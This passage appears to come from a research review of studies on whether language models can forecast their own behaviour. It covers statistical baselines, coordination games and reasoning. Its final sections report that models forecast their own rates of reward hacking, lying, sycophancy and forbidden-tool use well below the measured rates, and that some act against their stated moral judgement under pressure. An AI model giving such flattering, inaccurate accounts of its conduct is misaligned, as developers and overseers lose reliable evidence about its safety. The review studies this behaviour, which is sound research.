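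In a separate experiment, the same six models read records of one another's past behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, made better forecasts from a model's record than the model itself did, with an average correlation of 0.28 against 0.19, even though the model could combine the record with any inside knowledge it had. This could reflect the analyst's general skill, so Blandfort and Pawar also compared the same reader's forecasts from its own record and from other models' records. The correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's.

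### How much was there to know?

A model can't show special knowledge of itself on a test where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of reliable variation that other models' behaviour does not explain as

1 − (r_pool / c)²

where r_pool is the correlation between the target's rates and the average rates of other models, and c is the noise ceiling. With r_pool = 0.6 and c = 0.9, the share is 0.56. It is about 0.04 for the exam and 0.10 for reward hacking, so the lack of a self-advantage on those tests means little. It is much higher for DiscrimEval and the two τ² tests, and reaches about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules.

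The τ² tests are thus the best place to look for self-knowledge, and on both of them the question about the model did better than the question about agents in general, by 0.20. This weakly suggests self-knowledge. Each τ² test has only seven conditions in the final data, and with seven points, two unrelated quantities show a correlation stronger than 0.4, positive or negative, more than a third of the time. Other models' forecasts about themselves also did about as well on these tests as the target's own. The model also saw only the opening of a long interaction, so it had to forecast the customer's behaviour as well as its own.

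Another positive sign is that forecasts based on the exact items still correlated with the target's behaviour after Blandfort and Pawar accounted for the average behaviour of other models (correlation 0.12, confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). This could come from self-knowledge or from a good general understanding of the items that the average of this particular group of models doesn't capture.

Larger models did not clearly do better. On the four tests that allow a comparison, the frontier models' forecasts from a description were 0.02 more accurate than the smaller models', with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which is too wide to rule out a useful improvement. Blandfort and Pawar wrote down their main claims before they scored the final data, and nine of the thirteen held as stated. One of the three that failed had predicted a small self-advantage on PropensityBench and the exam. The advantage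 fell from 0.21 in the development data to −0.11 in the final data on PropensityBench, and from 0.17 to 0.03 on the exam.

### When other models' behaviour is the best forecast

Blandfort and Pawar got the highest average in the table, 0.53, by using the average rate at which the other models showed the behaviour as the forecast, with no model making a prediction. This is a version of the own-answer baseline that uses many outsiders instead of one.

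The figure suggests that framing the task as prediction lowers accuracy. The outsiders' own behaviour in the task predicted the target much better than the same outsiders' answers to a prediction prompt (0.53 versus 0.35). Both scores average over about ten models, so averaging cannot explain this gap, though it helps explain why 0.53 is so far above the 0.24 that a single model scores when predicting itself.

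Several other things could account for the remaining 0.18. The behavioural rates often draw on more data. In the reward hacking test, Blandfort and Pawar measured behaviour on 60 questions per subject, while a model's forecast covered only 20 of them. Behavioural rates also reflect how hard the questions are. If the chemistry questions in the exam are hard, most models will get more of them wrong, even if none of them could have judged the difficulty in advance. The exam scores also depend on the answer key, which the researchers have and the forecaster does not. A model that is confidently wrong will forecast success even if it knows exactly what it will answer.

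The gap varies widely between tests. On MASK, the outsiders' behaviour reached 0.73 and their forecasts only 0.17. On DiscrimEval and agentic misalignment there was almost no gap, and on the τ² policy test the forecasts did better. If answering prediction prompts lowered scores in general, the gap should be more even across tests, though some tests have so few conditions that their individual figures are unreliable.

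To isolate the frame cost, a researcher would compare a single outsider's own answers with its predictions, using one run of each prompt per item. Any loss would then come from the change of prompt, not from the number of models or runs. Blandfort and Pawar use their average of other models to separate shared behaviour from behaviour specific to one model. They do not present it as a measure of the frame cost, and they say that self-prediction does not have to beat it.

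### Evidence for a self-advantage

Naphade and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They gave eleven models, including GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B, four tasks of about 200 items each:

- predicting the word at a given position in the model's answer to a creative writing prompt
- forecasting the probabilities it will give for two actions in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it
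- working out which of several similar prompts produced a given text
- guessing a secret word from ten clues that a copy of the model wrote

For each target model, the paper compares the model's score at predicting itself with the average score of other models predicting it. Models generally predicted themselves better than the others did (p = 0.021), although the paper does not name the statistical test. This held for weak models as well as strong ones. Qwen3 235B had the lowest self-prediction scores but still predicted itself better than the other models did.

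If every model serves as both target and predictor, differences in skill are unlikely to explain a self-prediction advantage across the whole group. Naphade and colleagues also show their results after removing each predictor's average skill and each target's average predictability, much as in the Llama and GPT example but with logarithms of the scores. This controls for skill better than most studies do.

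Naphade and colleagues do not control for resemblance, but they do check that the models' ordinary answers differ, by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. They reason that if there is no standard answer to memorise, success must come from introspection. The check makes it less likely that a model scores well by giving an answer that every model would give. But, as with items chosen for disagreement, different answers also give a target that simply does the task a larger advantage over an outsider that does the same.

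The choice of dilemmas adds to this problem. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three models disagreed most about the right action. Two of the three, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, were also among the models tested. On these dilemmas, a model's quick opinion may be a fair guide to its own later answer but not to another model's.

The clue task measures resemblance between models almost directly. A model that associates a word with unusual things will write unusual clues, and a copy with the same associations will interpret them more easily. This doesn't require self-knowledge of the associations. Nearly all models also scored above 90%, which leaves little room for differences between them.

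Another doubt is that the outsiders may have been predicting themselves instead of the target model. In the word task, the model must give the word "you will output", and in the dilemma task it must focus on "your specific biases and tendencies as an AI model". The text-matching prompt begins "I generated the following text". The paper lists no version that names another model as the target. If the outsiders received these same prompts, the researchers scored their self-predictions against a different model. A low score would then show that the outsider differs from the target, but not how well it could predict the target if asked.

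The own-answer baseline would settle much of this. In the word task, it would measure how often an outsider's actual third word matches the target's. If the outsider's predictions match the target's word only as often as that, the outsider has forecast nothing about the target. Naphade and colleagues do not report this baseline, so their result is good evidence that a model's answers to these prompts fit its own behaviour best, but it does not show why.

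The result from Naphade and colleagues may also conflict less with the null results than it first appears to. Like them, Song and colleagues found that a model's answers fitted its own probabilities better than those of unrelated models, but this advantage disappeared when they compared the model with a near-copy. Naphade and colleagues tested no near-copies. Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates across many situations, where doing one task and reporting the answer helps less.

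*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* provides further evidence of a self-advantage in untrained models. A target's own explanations helped a separate predictor more than an outsider's did, even when the outsider was a stronger model. The advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 family, which does not reason before answering, so access to reasoning that outsiders do not see probably does not fully explain it. The outsiders again came from different families than the target, so a near-copy of the target would be a harder test.

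### Guessing a partner's choice

Games offer another way to study how a model predicts others, because a player often does best by anticipating a partner. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, adapted an experiment that economists had run with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. A player sees a short list of options, such as Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. There are three versions of the instructions:

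- **Pick:** choose any option and earn its points.
- **Guess:** say what a partner chooses, and earn points only if the guess is right.
- **Coordinate:** choose an option, and earn points only if the partner chooses the same one.

The pick version is close to an original task prompt, and the guess version is a cross-prediction on the same list. Comparing them could therefore show whether a model's own pick predicts a partner's pick better than its explicit guess does.

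The study scores each version with a coordination index, the probability that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. If mⱼ of n players chose option j, the index is

CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Multiplying it by the number of options gives a normalised score. With five options, the score is 5 if all the answers are the same and about 1 if they are random. Aharon and colleagues ran each model 90 times per question, with the options in three different orders, and pooled the answers of related models. The table gives the average scores under the plain instructions for three Llama models and two Qwen models.

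| City and players | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, people | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Amsterdam, Llama | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Amsterdam, Qwen | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, people | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Nottingham, Llama | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Nottingham, Qwen | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

People's picks varied widely, but their answers converged when they had to think about a partner. The models' picks were already fairly concentrated, and the guess instructions changed this little. In the Llama family, guesses were more spread out than picks. A high score for picks shows only that the models have similar preferences or habits, since picking didn't require them to match anyone.

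The index compares guesses with guesses and picks with picks, but never a guess with a partner's pick. No study seems to have reported whether a model's explicit guess or its own pick is the better forecast of a partner in such a game. The published scores do set a limit, however. Let pⱼ be the share of picks that went to option j, and gⱼ the share of guesses. Two picks match with a probability of about Σpⱼ², and a guess matches a pick with a probability of Σgⱼpⱼ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

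Σgⱼpⱼ ≤ √(Σgⱼ² × Σpⱼ²)

The same limit holds for the normalised averages across questions. For Llama in Amsterdam, guesses can score at most √(1.79 × 2.02) ≈ 1.90 against the family's picks, while the picks score 2.02 against each other. In Nottingham, guesses can score at most 2.11, while the picks score 2.21. Llama's explicit guesses must therefore do worse on average than its own picks when the partner is another run from the same family. Qwen's guesses could do better than its picks by at most 0.02 in Amsterdam and 0.06 in Nottingham.

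The guesses could have been much more accurate, since always guessing a model's favourite option matches a new run more often than another pick by the same model does. A model that knew its favourite and expected its partner to share it should therefore guess that option more often than it picks it.

However, the models had little reason to expect such a partner. The instructions describe it only as "another LLM". A model that knew itself well could reasonably spread its guesses if it thought its partner might be quite different. The original participants, by contrast, knew that their partner was another person in the same experiment. The limit above applies only to partners from the same family, and not to how well Llama's guesses would fit Qwen's picks.

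One variant of the instructions places the player in Amsterdam or Nottingham and, where there is a partner, describes it as a human from that city. With the Amsterdam instructions, Qwen's guesses became much more alike, and their score rose from 1.82 to 3.00. The score for picks rose slightly more, from 1.77 to 2.98, even though the pick version has no partner. Mentioning the city therefore probably caused most of the increase by making some options stand out, rather than by telling Qwen about its partner.

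Some models did give reasons that concerned the partner. They often chose the first option on the list, on the grounds that another language model would do so. That is a theory about language models in general, and it works only if both players see the options in the same order. Aharon and colleagues shuffled the order between runs, and the instructions did not specify which order the partner would see.

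*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which also studies coordination games, sorts such reasons into categories. One is choosing the first answer that comes to mind, and another is choosing the answer most likely to come to the other player's mind. Further categories cover players who expect their partner to be guessing about them in turn, and options that stand out to anyone trying to coordinate, such as the Eiffel Tower as a meeting point in Paris. Applying this scheme to the guess version could show how often a model says it is thinking about its partner. Researchers would still need to check the guesses against a named partner's picks, with the model's own picks as the baseline.

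## Can a quick prediction stand in for a long deliberation?

Many self-prediction tests let a model reason before it acts, or work through many steps, but require the prediction immediately. The prediction can then differ from the model's behavior just because deliberation changed the answer. Banning reasoning before the prediction matters little in the tasks of Binder and colleagues, since most need only a few words in response. It matters more for moral dilemmas, logic problems and forecasts of real events.

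### What the mismatch does to the score

Suppose a researcher runs the original task with written reasoning switched off and uses that immediate answer to forecast the model's reasoned choice. Call the score of this forecast m. With R as the test-retest ceiling for reasoned choices and s as the self-prediction score, the frame cost splits into two parts:

R − s = (R − m) + (m − s)

R − m is the loss from leaving out deliberation, and m − s is the loss from asking for a prediction instead of an answer. If R is 0.95 and m is 0.80, a model that has only its immediate answer and reports it perfectly scores 0.80. Its frame cost is 0.15, all of it from leaving out deliberation.

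The size of R − m depends on the task. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios with reasoning switched on and then off, or as close to off as the service allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash changed their majority verdict on 1% of scenarios, GPT-5.5 on 6%, DeepSeek-V3.1 on 8% and Qwen3.5 on 9%. A perfect report of the immediate verdict would therefore have matched the reasoned verdict at least 91% of the time. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since repeated runs in the same mode disagreed on up to seven scenarios.

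The changes were concentrated in contested scenarios. Without reasoning, the five models disagreed on 21 scenarios, and reasoning changed the level of agreement on 14 of those, so these 21 must account for more than half of the 25 changed verdicts. R − m should therefore be larger than these overall rates suggest in studies that select dilemmas for disagreement, as several do.

Immediate answers are a much worse substitute for reasoned ones on logic problems. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested small Gemma and Qwen models on yes-or-no questions. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B was right 65.4% of the time without written reasoning and 89.6% with it. Its immediate and reasoned answers must therefore differ on at least 24.2% of the questions, so even if it reported its immediate answers perfectly, it could match at most 75.8% of its reasoned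 ones.

An outside model could predict Gemma's reasoned answers better than Gemma does without knowing anything about Gemma. Qwen 2.5 7B got 78.4% of the same questions right when answering immediately. If errors were independent, Qwen's immediate answers would match Gemma's reasoned answers about 72% of the time, compared with about 62% for Gemma's own immediate answers. Gemma's errors with and without reasoning probably overlap more than they would by chance, which would narrow the difference. Still, a negative self-advantage on such a task may only show that the outside model is better at answering quickly.

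When reasoning adds little, a model's final answer can often be read from its activations before the reasoning starts. Cox and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the final answer from activations at the last token before the reasoning. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe rates a random "yes" case above a random "no" case (0.5 for guessing). On questions about anachronisms, social norms and sports, the AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. On logical deduction, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

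Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a probe could sometimes read a model's decision about whether to call a tool before the model had produced any reasoning tokens. When they pushed the activations towards the opposite decision, the model's behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision. A quick prediction of choices settled this early could in principle be accurate, if the model can report what the probe detects.

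### Predicting the outcome of one's own reasoning

Naphade and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its reasoned answer better than its immediate answer does. They generated ethical dilemmas by combining six moral conflicts, such as justice against mercy, with five relationships, five settings and five complications. Each dilemma offers two actions, A and B. For each one they collected three pairs of probabilities:

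- **p, the reasoned answer.** The model thinks through the dilemma step by step, explains its reasoning and states how likely it is to take each action. The researchers average ten runs.
- **p′, the prediction.** The prompt announces that the model is about to solve the dilemma by step-by-step reasoning, tells it not to solve it yet, and asks what probabilities its "future self" will give. The model replies without written reasoning, again ten times.
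- **p\*, the immediate answer.** The model states its own probabilities straight away, with no mention of a future self.

Naphade and colleagues then compared KL(p‖p′) with KL(p‖p\*), averaged over the dilemmas. In GPT-5.2, the prediction was much closer to the reasoned answer than the immediate answer was. They conclude that the model can access its long-term policy without carrying out the reasoning.

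In an invented example, a model decides whether to report a colleague's mistake. After reasoning, it assigns a probability of 0.70 to reporting it and 0.30 to staying silent.

| Forecast | Report | Stay silent | Divergence from p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, p′ | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.006 |
| Immediate answer, p\* | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.324 |
| Even split | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.082 |

The quick prediction fits p better than the immediate answer does here, but a fresh run with full reasoning would probably fit p better than either.

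The last row of the table shows why a low divergence is weak evidence of self-knowledge. An even split contains no information about the model or the dilemma, yet it beats the immediate answer by a wide margin because KL divergence heavily penalises a forecast that gives a small probability to something that happens fairly often. Asking the model to predict may therefore lower the divergence simply by making it hedge.

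Averaging over runs makes hedging more likely to help. If seven reasoned runs give reporting a probability of 1 and three give it 0, p is 0.70, although no single run was undecided. But *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), a comparison of 14 models on 27 moral dilemmas, found that reasoning makes models more decisive. Hedging would help less if the reasoned probabilities were extreme. To test how much hedging matters, a researcher could score an even split on the same dilemmas, along with a version of p\* moved towards 0.5 by a fixed amount. If the adjusted p\* did as well as p′, the prediction would have added only hedging.

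### Self-knowledge or a more careful answer?

The prediction prompt may also work as an instruction to answer more carefully. A model told that a step-by-step analysis is coming may give more weight to the considerations such an analysis would raise. Its prediction would then move towards the reasoned answer because both respond better to the dilemma, even if the model had no information about itself.

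Small changes to a prompt can have this kind of effect. *Think Fast* (2026), which measured what models can do without written reasoning, found that repeating the question moderately improved the immediate answers of GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus models. Adding up to 1,000 filler tokens that counted upwards had practically no effect. The tasks had correct answers, so the result may not carry over to dilemmas, but it shows that an immediate answer can improve even when the prompt doesn't mention the model.

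*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how much of the effect of moral reasoning a single sentence can reproduce. Its scenarios pressure a model to break a rule. In one, a hospital worker can save three jobs by entering a false waiting time. When OLMo-3-7B-Instruct reasoned about what was at stake, the probability of the violation was 0.077 lower than when it only restated the situation within the same word limit. Adding a sentence to the restatement to name the norm at stake lowered the probability by 0.025, about a third as much.

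That share is uncertain, with an interval from 18% to 64%, and most of the reasoning reached the length limit before it finished. The sentence also named a specific norm, whereas the prompt by Naphade and colleagues only states that reasoning will follow. The comparison is useful mainly as a model for the missing control, because it separates the effect of a prompt's content from the effects of reasoning and extra length.

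One control for the dilemmas would be to ask for the probabilities that a careful, step-by-step analysis would support, without mentioning the model or its future. If the answers fitted p as well as p′ does, the reference to the self would not be improving the fit. Naphade and colleagues may have partly run this control. They print two versions of the immediate prompt. One includes the instruction to "think carefully through the scenario" before giving probabilities and the other does not, and they do not specify which one produced the GPT-5.2 result. Neither version mentions a long analysis.

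Another control would keep the prediction prompt but ask GPT-5.2 what a different, named model will conclude after reasoning. If these predictions matched GPT-5.2's own reasoned answers as well as its self-predictions do, its predictions would not be specific to the model it was asked about. The cross-model comparison in the same paper can't test this because GPT-5.2 was not among its eleven models.

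Asking the model to predict its own immediate answer would also help, because that prompt still asks for a self-prediction but leaves out the deliberation. If the reply stayed close to p\*, the mention of reasoning would be what moves p′. If the reply still moved towards p, the request to predict would be the cause, perhaps because it makes the model hedge.

### What the attention analysis can support

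To find out how the prediction prompt changes the answer, Naphade and colleagues examined Qwen3-32B, an open model whose activations they could inspect. They used the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into the answer the model would give if processing stopped there. In a sample dilemma, the immediate answer and the prediction diverged at layer 60, near the end of the network.

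They then looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to processing the current one. At layer 60, the final token's attention weight on itself was 0.059 in the immediate prompt and 0.008 in the prediction prompt, where attention was spread more widely. Entropy, which measures this spread, was on average 0.53 higher in the prediction prompt across the dilemmas, a highly significant difference.

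Naphade and colleagues tested whether the spread of attention affects the answer by replacing the attention pattern in the immediate run with the one from the prediction run. This reproduced 23.9% of the shift between the two answers. They call the mechanism "attention diffusion" and conjecture that it leads the model to analyze the dilemma more carefully and broadly, as written reasoning would.

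That conjecture fits the careful-answer explanation at least as well as it fits self-knowledge. The replacement experiment is good evidence that the prediction prompt changes how Qwen processes the text and that this change affects its answer. But the experiment does not identify any information about Qwen's own tendencies, and it leaves about three quarters of the shift unexplained. The prediction prompt is also longer, so attention is spread over more tokens, and the paper reports no comparison with an unrelated prompt of the same length. Finally, an analysis of Qwen does not establish what happens in GPT-5.2.

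### Predicting where the reasoning will turn

Even a model that correctly predicts its conclusion may fail to predict what its reasoning will depend on. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested this with forecasts of real events. The paper defines a crux as a question on which a model's repeated forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. Suppose a model forecasts several times whether Frontier Airlines will go bankrupt. If the forecasts differ on how much a rival's bankruptcy matters, that question is a crux. The airline's cash is not a crux if every forecast makes the same assumption about it, however important it is.

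The main test used 59 games from a US college basketball tournament. Each team had three scouting reports, and GPT-5.4-nano forecast each game nine times, once for each pairing of one team's report with the other's. The same model then compared all 36 pairs of forecasts and listed the cruxes, the factual questions on which they differed. In separate prompts, it read all six reports and predicted the cruxes without seeing any forecast. For Iowa State against Kentucky, it predicted that free throws might be decisive. One crux in the actual forecasts was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

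To score the predictions, Reber and colleagues drew up to 25 cruxes from each list, pooled them and grouped those about the same fact. The overlap is the share of groups that contain cruxes from both lists. A crux with no match forms its own group and can never count as shared, so even two similar lists can have a low overlap. The researchers therefore computed a baseline by keeping the groups and randomly reassigning the labels "predicted" and "found". With 25 cruxes of each kind, a group of two gets both labels 51% of the time, and a group of three gets both 77% of the time.

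The overlap averaged 13.4%, against a baseline of 39.2%, which is the overlap expected if both lists were random draws from the same collection of cruxes. A score below the baseline means that the model predicted systematically different questions from those its forecasts disagreed on. The predicted questions may still have been sensible, and the score does not mean that the model predicted worse than a guesser would.

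A single completed forecast was a much better guide than the predicted cruxes. When Reber and colleagues compared cruxes extracted from one forecast with those from the others, the overlap was 6.4 points below its baseline, whereas the predicted cruxes fell 26.8 points short on the same material. One forecast still could not replace nine, since its cruxes covered only 28.6% of those found in the others, compared with 37.8% for a random selection of the same size.

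The wording of the model's predictions explains some of the shortfall. Only 32% of the predicted cruxes stated a specific value, such as a turnover rate, compared with 91% of those from the forecasts. When the researchers asked for more specific cruxes, the gap fell from 24.7 to 16.4 points, but only because the baseline changed. The overlap stayed at about 17%, so being more specific did not help the model find the right questions.

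The prediction prompts may also have misled the model. One of the five says that many analysts "have this same evidence", but each forecast used only one report per team. The reports sometimes contradicted one another, even on how many games Iowa State had won, so two forecasts could differ because they used different reports. A model that relied on the prompt would have had no basis for predicting such differences.

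Reber and colleagues also tested how much the result depends on the models. GPT-5.4-nano and Qwen3-32B each predicted the cruxes of their own forecasts, and each also served as the extractor, which lists the cruxes in finished forecasts. With three standards for treating two cruxes as the same, this gave twelve combinations. The predictions scored below their baselines in all of them, by 8.4 to 19.4 points with 12 cruxes per list and by 12.2 to 28.3 points with 25. Changing only the extractor moved the gap by about 11 points, so the size of the shortfall, though not its direction, depends heavily on how the researchers measure it.

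When the forecaster, predictor and extractor were varied separately, a model predicted the cruxes of its own forecasts about one point better than those of the other model's forecasts. It gained about another point when it was also the extractor, perhaps because the predicted and extracted cruxes were then worded in a similar style. Both effects are small compared with the variation between repeated sets of predictions, which changed the gap by up to 2.2 points. The advantage on a model's own forecasts was statistically significant in only two of six comparisons.

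In the basketball prompts, the researchers asked where "reasonable analysts" would disagree, much as in the generic-subject control. None of these prompts was about the model itself, so the study cannot show whether a question about "you" would have helped. A second set of questions, from the forecasting site Metaculus, did include a prompt about what independent copies of the model would dispute. But GPT-5.4 made the predictions and the smaller GPT-5-nano wrote the forecasts, so the researchers compared GPT-5.4's answers with a different model's reasoning.

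## Do the errors lean towards flattering answers?

Suppose a model breaks a rule on 20 of 100 items. A forecast that is wrong on a random fifth of the items will miss about 4 of the 20 violations and raise about 16 false alarms. A forecast of no violations is also right on 80 items, but it misses all 20 violations. Both forecasts have the same agreement, and so the same frame cost, but a developer who relied on the second would conclude that the model is safe.

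Asking repeatedly reduces random error but does nothing about a consistent lean. For forecasts of rates, let b be the average of the forecast minus the measured rate, called the signed bias, and let σ be the typical size of the random error around it. The average of n independent forecasts has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n

Averaging 25 forecasts reduces a typical random error of σ = 0.10 to 0.02, but it doesn't reduce the bias, b. If b is −0.15, the average forecast for a behaviour with a true rate of 0.20 will stay near 0.05. Correlation doesn't reveal this bias because it ignores the overall level of the forecasts. A researcher could correct for a known bias, but only if it were similar across behaviours.

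### Naming the model shifts the forecast

Blandfort and Pawar measured this bias across their nine tests. When models saw only a description of the situation, their forecasts about themselves averaged 0.19 below the measured rates. When they saw the exact test items, the gap was 0.09. When models answered the same questions about AI agents in general, their forecasts were only 0.07 and 0.02 too low.

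In six of the tests, a high rate means misbehaviour. Naming the model instead of agents in general lowered the forecast on these tests by 0.15 when the model saw a description (interval 0.11 to 0.19) and by 0.09 when it saw the exact items (0.07 to 0.12). The table shows each test separately. The first two columns of numbers give the signed bias when the model saw a description, and the last two give the effect of naming the model. Some differences are off by 0.01 because of rounding.

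| Test | A high rate means | Bias, about itself | Bias, about agents in general | Effect of naming, description | Effect of naming, exact items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | misbehaviour | −0.08 | 0.05 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| Reward hacking | misbehaviour | −0.02 | 0.31 | −0.32 | −0.05 |
| τ² policy | misbehaviour | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| PropensityBench | misbehaviour | −0.42 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.11 |
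| MASK | misbehaviour | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| Agentic misalignment | misbehaviour | −0.33 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| τ² transfer | handing over to a human | −0.38 | −0.11 | −0.27 | −0.05 |
| Capability | correct answers | −0.08 | −0.15 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| DiscrimEval | neither good nor bad | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The word "you" slightly raised forecasts of exam accuracy, which is the flattering direction for that test, so it does not simply pull every forecast towards zero. On DiscrimEval, where the score is a difference between demographic groups and neither direction flatters the model, the effect was small or absent. The large drop in forecasts of handing a customer to a human is harder to classify, because handing over breaks no rule but a model might treat it as a failure to handle the request.

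A more flattering forecast can also be more accurate. In the reward hacking test, models given only a description forecast their own rate almost exactly but overestimated the rate for agents in general by 0.31, so nearly all of the difference came from pessimism about other systems. On MASK, models that saw the exact items overestimated their own lying by 0.15 and lying by agents in general by 0.28. The effect of naming the model is therefore evidence of a double standard, but judging whether a forecast would mislead a developer about safety requires the signed bias.

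Self-predictions would have badly misled anyone who relied on them for PropensityBench, the forbidden-tool test. When given a description, every model predicted a rate of tool use of almost exactly zero in every situation. The bias was −0.42, so the models that Blandfort and Pawar could score must have used the tool in about 42% of cases. Most of this error isn't specific to self-prediction, since forecasts for agents in general were also 0.35 too low. But the general forecasts varied with the situation and had a correlation of 0.26 with behaviour.

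More information about the test sometimes made the denials worse. Blandfort and Pawar told six smaller models how PropensityBench increases the pressure and what counts as a violation, and five of them still answered exactly 0% every time. In the reward hacking test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite forecast an average rate of 0.75 from the ordinary description. When it was told that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points, its forecast fell to 0.00, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 0.44 to 0.08. Similar explanations slightly improved forecasts of exam accuracy, where the question doesn't sound like an accusation.

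Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison between the two subjects after they had seen the results on the final data, and they call it descriptive. They had predicted in advance only that models' forecasts about themselves would not exceed the measured rates on average in any test, and that PropensityBench would be the worst. Both predictions held on the eight tests they covered.

### Judging an action and taking it

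A model might also err in this direction if it answered the prediction prompt by saying what it ought to do. How misleading that would be depends on how often the model acts against its own judgment. Reblitz-Richardson measured how often OLMo-3-7B-Instruct does so in 248 scenarios, including the one about the hospital worker who can save jobs by entering a false waiting time.

Each scenario had two prompts. In the action prompt, the model played a worker, Dana, and had to reply at once with the letter of an option. In the other, it read the same facts about Dana, gave its reasons, and named the option she should choose. Reblitz-Richardson ran the action prompt 32 times and counted a gap when the model's stable judgment favoured an option that kept the rule but most of the runs broke it. In the hospital scenario, the model judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but it entered the false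 one in 20 of the 32 runs.

The gap appeared in 19% of the scenarios that could be scored. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because the two prompts differ in wording and in room to reason, and a model may change its answer by chance. Rewording the judgment prompt alone changed the chosen option in 30% of scenarios. Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote a second version of every scenario without the incentive, replacing the bonus and the threatened jobs with mundane details. This version kept the same options and prompts, including the switch from "you" to "Dana" and the difference in room to reason, and was subject to the same kind of random variation. The gap in this version was 10%.

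The excess over this null can be attributed to pressure if noise and wording matter about equally with and without the incentive. Across the 100 scenarios with a usable result in both versions, the excess was 0.10 (interval 0.00 to 0.19). A finer measure uses the probability the model gives the violating option. Under pressure, this was 0.44 when acting and 0.26 when judging, compared with 0.28 and 0.16 without pressure. The excess on this measure was 0.054 (0.021 to 0.086). It rose to 0.079 in scenarios where the model gave the same answer to all four wordings of the judgment prompt, so unstable judgments are an unlikely explanation.

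These figures come from scenarios in which the pressured model broke the rule at least 15% of the time. Reblitz-Richardson did not apply that filter to the versions without pressure, which makes an excess more likely to appear. However, OLMo-3 and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still showed an excess across the full set of scenarios. The test detected none in Tulu 3, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B (run without reasoning). Tulu 3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct start from the same base weights, so the difference between them must come from their later training.

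A model's answer that Dana should enter the true waiting time is a moral judgment, not a prediction of what the model will do, so the model has not mispredicted anything if it then enters the false time. The gap of 0.19 would therefore be an error rate for self-prediction only if the model gave its moral judgment when asked for a prediction.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gives some reason to think that models err towards flattering answers. The study tested six models with three questions about someone who witnesses a crime by a stranger, colleague, friend or relative: whether it is right to report it, whether people report it, and "Do you report it in that situation?" All six nearly always judged reporting to be right, but they expected people to report much less often, especially when the culprit was close to the witness. Their answers about themselves were closer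 to their judgments of what is right than to their predictions about people.

That study recorded only answers, not actions, and a model could take "Do you report it?" as a request to choose. If models answer prediction prompts with their judgments but act against those judgments under pressure, their predictions will tend to be too favourable. No study here tests all of this together. A third prompt for each of Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios, asking the model which option it would choose as Dana, would show whether its predictions are closer to its judgments or its actions.

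### Stated preferences and actual choices

Related studies compare stated preferences, the values a model endorses when asked, with revealed preferences, the values its choices in particular cases imply. The result can depend heavily on which answers the researcher allows. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models using Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two methods rank the values. Many earlier studies make the model choose between two options, so a model with no preference must still pick one, and the researcher records that pick as a preference.

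Mahajan and colleagues excluded weak preferences by letting the models stay neutral or abstain when asked for their stated preferences. This substantially raised the correlation between the stated preferences and the models' forced choices in concrete cases. When the models could also abstain in the concrete cases, they declined to choose so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below. The same models can thus appear fairly consistent or entirely inconsistent, depending on which answers the questions allow. Putting a model's stated preferences in its system prompt did not reliably make its choices match them on AIRiskDilemmas, a set of dilemmas about AI behaviour.

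Neutral answers also make the direction of a gap hard to measure, because a researcher can't score them as too favourable or too harsh. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) had to leave Claude out of its analysis of deviations because the model's answers to the basic prompts were so neutral that it had no consistent stated preference to compare with its choices.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, did find a clear direction. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B fifteen sets of questionnaire-style choices, such as how to divide money or whether to pay for an environmental benefit. The models also played three games in which self-interest can conflict with the common good. For each setting, Abels and colleagues estimated how much weight a model gave to its own payoff X, its partner's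 payoff Y, the inequality between them and the environment. The part of their formula that concerns the two payoffs is

(1 − θ) X + θ Y

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures altruism. Suppose a player can keep a token worth 1, or contribute it to a common fund that returns 0.6 to the player and 0.8 to the partner. If θ is 0.5, keeping the token is worth 0.5 and contributing it is worth 0.7, so the player contributes. If θ is 0, the values are 1 and 0.6, and the player keeps it.

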